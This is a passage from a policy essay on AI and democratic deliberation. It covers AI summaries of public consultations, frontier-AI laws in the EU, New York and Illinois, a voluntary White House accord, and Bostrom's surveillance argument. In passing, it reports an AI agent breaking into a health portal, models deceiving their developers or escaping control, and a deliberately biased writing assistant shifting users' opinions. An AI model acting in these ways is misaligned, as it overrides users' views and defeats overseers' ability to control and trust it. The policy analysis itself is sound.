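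Enríquez and colleagues also want AI kept at a distance from formal decisions, and they cite Lazar and Manuali in support, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The hard cases lie between conversation and decision. For example, if 50,000 people comment on a bill and legislators read only a five-page AI summary, whatever the summary leaves out can't affect their vote. The philosopher Bernard Reber makes a related complaint in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2025), that most such platforms offer "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools".

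Organisers could reasonably use AI to translate, transcribe and sort contributions, but leave people to write the recommendations and vote on them. They should also publish the original contributions and, as Weinberg suggests, show participants how the system classified what they wrote so that they can object. In a consultation of 50,000 people, few would check, but the 200 with an unusual concern would have the most reason to.

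### When the question is AI itself

Summaries need even more care when the subject is AI, because the companies that make the best tools have a stake in the outcome. Google DeepMind, for example, built the Habermas Machine and also develops frontier AI. Suppose a group is divided over how fast to develop AI. One draft says development should continue under strict safeguards, and another says it should wait until strict safeguards exist. Many members might accept either, so whichever draft the system offers first could become the group's position, but only the second would delay the company's next model.

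An AI moderator could favour one side of a discussion without anyone intending it, because a model's habits of wording depend on choices its developer made in training. The public has had a say in those choices only in experiments such as Collective Constitutional AI. To test how much such habits matter, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI writing assistant set to favour one side. Those people wrote more in favour of that side, and their opinions, measured afterwards, had moved the same way. The assistant's bias was deliberate and probably stronger than a moderator's would be, but many of the participants didn't notice it.

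Organisers could test an AI moderator for bias before using it. They could give it 100 invented contributions, 60 for slowing AI development and 40 against, then reverse the numbers and see whether the summary reverses too. They could also compare summaries of the same contributions by models from several companies. This would reveal wording that depends on the model, but matching summaries could still be biased, because the models could make the same mistake and the companies may share an interest in continuing AI development.

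The safest course is for human facilitators to draft the conclusions, even if that limits how many people can take part. This can work for an assembly of 100, whose members have time to read everything the others write, but not for a consultation of 50,000 people.

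## How the governance of AI can support or weaken public deliberation

Members of an assembly can only discuss what they know, and a few companies hold most of the facts about frontier AI. Governments can help inform citizens by requiring these companies to publish test results. Labels on fake videos help citizens discuss the issues, and parliamentary votes let them decide through the people they elected. Other ways of governing AI leave information and decisions with companies or officials, and some could make people afraid to speak.

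### What citizens would learn from three laws

The European Union, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models. The American laws are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315. Both apply their main duties to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million.

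| | EU AI Act | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits start on 1 January 2028 |
| What citizens can read | A summary of the training data, and sometimes a summary of the safety report | The company's safety framework, and a summary of its risk assessment for each new model | The same, plus a redacted audit report every year |
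| What stays confidential | Technical documentation, full safety reports, reports of serious incidents | Incident reports, and assessments of risks from models used inside the company | The same, plus the full audit report |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York |

In both states, the framework must describe how the company handles catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company sets its own thresholds for when a model is dangerous, but it must follow the framework it publishes. It can black out trade secrets and security details if it describes the kind of information it removed and explains why. It must also publish and justify any important change within 30 days,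 so a reporter could notice if a company loosened its rules just before a release.

Citizens would learn much less about accidents. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the definition covers little besides death, injury, enormous damage and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into a New York health website, as OpenAI's agent did with Australia's Medicare portal, the company would probably not have to report it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the state's new AI office can make further rules, so New York could close this gap without a new law.

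New York and Illinois both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. From 2028, New York's office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly summary that leaves out the companies' names, and Illinois will do much the same from 2029. A legislator might learn that companies had reported three incidents, but not which companies or what their models did.

The best argument for confidentiality is that companies will report more honestly if their reports stay out of the news. American aviation supports this. Since 1976 pilots have sent confidential reports of mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and NASA publishes many of them with the names removed, so readers can still learn what went wrong. New York could publish an account of each AI incident in the same way, although with so few AI companies, readers would sometimes guess which company was involved.

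### Who checks the companies

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor can read unredacted documents and must not have a financial interest in the company, though the company pays the fee. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)).

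The auditor checks whether a company has obeyed the law and followed its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. A company that promised little could therefore pass easily. But voters who read that a company had broken its own safety rules would learn something important that they could not learn from its advertising.

### Labels on political content

Labels on AI content address a different gap in public knowledge. In a 2025 survey of Californians by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, only 8% were very confident that they could tell real content from fake online, and 57% were very concerned about deepfakes and other AI content in elections. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, with lighter rules for satire and art. The Act also requires labels on AI-written text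 about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

An AI label shows where a message came from, but not whether it is true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that people believed headlines less when they carried an AI label, even if they were accurate. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found that labelling a policy argument as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. Labels should therefore help most when voters need to know a message's origin, as with a fake video of a candidate. They will help less with a chatbot that mixes true and false claims in its arguments. Dishonest campaigns will also leave their fakes unlabelled, and voters used to labels may trust those fakes more.

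### The White House accord

The American federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Under the one-page accord, companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the whole process (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

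No public body has the power to enforce the accord itself. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports that Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would have to choose to bring a case. State law may give the promises more force, because New York and Illinois can fine a company for breaking them if it has copied them into its published framework. For a company with revenue above $500 million, the first fine could not exceed 0.2% of annual revenue.

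The accord's main advantage is speed. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Illinois's audits start a year later. Legislatures can also move quickly, however. The first amendment to the Illinois bill came on 11 May 2026, and the House passed it sixteen days later, which left the public little time to comment.

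Self-regulation has also worked in a dangerous industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded an institute to inspect each other's plants. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that it improved safety because every company knew another accident could ruin them all, and because a government regulator backed it. AI companies may share that fear, but no federal regulator backs their accord.

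The companies have a mixed record of keeping earlier promises. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the Biden White House in 2023. The average score was 53% overall and 17% on protecting models from theft. The scores rely on what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they said. The new accord has a similar problem, since none of its four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The accord could be a useful stopgap until Congress acts, but it would be a poor substitute for a law because voters couldn't tell whether it was working.

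### Value choices in technical language

Even a binding law can leave the most important choices to people whom nobody elected. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh calls this a democratic deficit. Almost everyone agrees that AI should serve the common good and respect values such as fairness and security, but people disagree about what these words require. He complains that policymakers and companies move straight from vague principles to legal clauses and technical measures, without a public debate in between. His example is the December 2023 negotiations over the EU's AI Act, which a small number of representatives held behind closed doors, with no way for citizens to take part or object.

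That example is weaker than it looks, because the negotiators represented elected governments and an elected Parliament, the Commission had consulted the public in 2020, and Parliament approved the final text in an open vote. His complaint applies better to what happens after such a vote. European standards bodies are writing the detailed requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. A standard for hiring software may have to specify how much more often the software can wrongly reject women than men. Statisticians can measure that gap but have no special authority to say how large a gap is acceptable.

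AI companies decide how dangerous a model has to be before they stop work on it. Nuclear regulators have made this kind of decision in public. In 1986, after inviting comments, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' ordinary risk of accidental death. People could argue that the number was too high or too low. AI companies' frameworks mostly describe dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and seldom give a probability of disaster that the company would accept.

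Defenders of the current approach can argue that parliaments lack the expertise to write tests for AI models, and that any tests they wrote would soon be out of date. This is a good reason to let specialists design the tests, and Coeckelbergh also accepts a role for experts, within limits that citizens can contest. Legislators could set the acceptable level of risk and require standards bodies to list the value choices they had made, so that an elected committee could change one without rewriting the rest. But nobody can yet estimate the chance of an AI disaster as well as engineers can for a reactor. A precise limit might therefore give a false sense of control, though a company that keeps its own limit vague faces the same uncertainty.

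### Rivalry with China

Officials can also remove a subject from public debate by treating it as a matter of national security. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, calls global dominance in AI "a national security imperative". In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. Most members of Congress who voted to fund the original Manhattan Project did not know what the money was for.

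Rivalry has also served as a reason to concentrate power in the executive. In December 2025 Trump issued an order to protect America's lead in AI, and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Companies can fairly object to fifty different sets of rules, and a national law replacing them would be just as democratic. But Congress had not passed one, so the order set the president against elected state legislatures with no law to replace theirs.

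The best argument for security controls is that some openness is dangerous, because anyone who steals an AI model can use it. Even with such controls, voters need to know how often models escape control and how large America's lead in AI is, because both facts bear on whether the country should slow down AI development.

Claims about a rival's strength need public checking most of all. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was in fact ahead, and in September 1961 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 long-range missile launchers. Voters could not have known this because the best evidence came from secret spy planes and satellites. Today's voters have no easy way to check what officials tell them about Chinese AI either.

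Military AI is even harder to debate. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national-security purposes, and New York and Illinois both exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. States have little power over federal agencies anyway. As a result, the public learns least about military uses of AI, which are the ones most like nuclear weapons.

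### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom makes the most far-reaching case for limiting freedom in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if people could have made nuclear bombs in a kitchen from sand, metal and glass.

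One part of his argument leads to preventive policing, which means stopping people before they act. It has four steps:

1. If research continues, someone may invent a cheap way for one person or a small group to kill on a vast scale.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use it, whatever the punishment.
3. Governments could not reliably prevent the invention or keep the means of using it out of people's hands.
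4. The only protection left would be to catch attackers beforehand, which would require watching what almost everyone does.

Invented numbers can illustrate why Bostrom thinks ordinary policing would fail. If one person in ten million would use such a weapon, the world would have 800 attackers. If police had a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, their chance of stopping all 800 would be 0.99^800, or about 0.03%. Even if they had a 99.99% chance of stopping each one, there would be about an 8% chance that at least one got through.

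Nobody knows whether the first step is true, and Bostrom does not claim to. The second is plausible. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass death and released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It also tried to make biological weapons but failed, despite having money and trained scientists, so wanting to kill millions has not yet been enough to do it.

The third step is the weakest, because most dangerous technologies need something scarce. Governments can track enriched uranium, and companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying. Training a frontier AI model requires huge data centres. In each case, inspectors can watch materials and sites instead of people. The step would hold for a dangerous computer file that anyone could copy and run at home, which is a good reason to stop such a file from spreading.

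The strongest argument for monitoring everyone is that, if all four steps held, it might still be better than letting civilisation end. Bostrom suggests that software could blur the images and hide people's identities unless something looked suspicious. But if a system wrongly flagged one harmless person in a thousand, it would flag eight million people worldwide, 10,000 for every real attacker. Someone would have to look into the lives of those flagged, many of whom would be researchers or campaigners who had read about weapons for good reasons.

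Monitoring can also silence people who are never arrested. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics dropped sharply after June 2013, when the public learned how much American intelligence agencies could see online. Other news could have contributed to the drop. In a small experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded people of government surveillance and found that those who considered it justified became less willing to voice opinions they thought unpopular. Doubt about an official account of AI risk would be one such opinion.

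Officials have misjudged dissent in the past as well. In 1982 President Reagan suggested that foreign agents had helped instigate the nuclear freeze campaign, but an FBI report released the next year found that the Soviet Union did not control it. A government that could watch everyone constantly would have had far more power to disrupt the campaign before the report came out. Bostrom recognises the danger of such surveillance, which he thinks could make a tyranny permanent. His argument therefore supports research into narrow controls on dangerous materials much better than it supports watching everyone now.

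### What arms inspectors could see

Nuclear arms control shows that governments can keep dangerous details secret and still let legislatures decide. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the other country destroy its missiles, but each country could first remove the warheads and guidance systems. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Inspectors could check whether the other side was complying without learning how to build its weapons.

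Anyone could read these treaties, and American senators could reject them. In May 1988 Senate leaders delayed debate on the missile treaty until negotiators had settled disputes over what inspectors could examine. The Senate then approved it by 93 votes to 5. In 1999 it rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, partly because opponents doubted that inspectors could detect cheating. Senators could make that decision without publishing the design of a warhead.

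The comparison has limits. Soviet citizens had no comparable debate, and the United States left the missile treaty in 2019 without a Senate vote. Missiles are also much easier to count than computer files. Still, the principle applies to AI, because an outside tester can examine a model on the company's computers without taking a copy. Illinois's audits already use a similar arrangement, in which companies can require auditors to read documents on site and forbid them to copy anything.

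### When a limit is justified

Some limits on deliberation are therefore reasonable, and four tests help identify them. The government should give its reasons in public, even if some details stay secret. The limit should have an end date, so that those who want to keep it must argue for it again. An elected body with access to the secret facts should review it. Someone outside the government or company should be able to contest it before a judge or another independent body.

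| | Public reasons | End date | Elected review | Way to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of New START inspections | Yes | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | The Senate approved the treaty | Senators could vote no |
| Redactions under the RAISE Act | Yes, in general terms | None | No review of individual redactions | Only the attorney general can sue |
| Trump's order against state AI laws | Yes | None | Congress could override it, but need not vote | States can defend their laws in court |
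| Watching everyone to prevent attacks | Yes, in principle | None while the danger lasts | Legislators would be under surveillance too | Hard for people who don't know what officials recorded |

The tests work best together. The Patriot Act let the government collect business records and set an end date for that power. Congress renewed the power several times while most citizens did not know that the government was using it to collect records of almost everyone's phone calls. A leak revealed this in 2013, and when the power next expired, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The end date forced Congress to vote, but it did little good until the public knew how the government was using the power.

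New York could easily improve the RAISE Act's rules on redactions. It could make redactions expire after five years, which is how long companies must already keep the full text, unless a company gave a new reason for them. It could also let a journalist who suspected that a company was hiding an embarrassing test result ask a judge to read the unredacted page in private and decide whether the redaction was justified.

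An emergency may leave no time for public deliberation beforehand. If a company discovered that its model could help a novice make a pathogen, a government might have to forbid disclosure of the method that same day. The government could still announce that it had found a biological danger, and let the ban lapse after 30 days unless a legislative committee renewed it. The company's own scientists should be able to tell that committee if they thought the danger was exaggerated.
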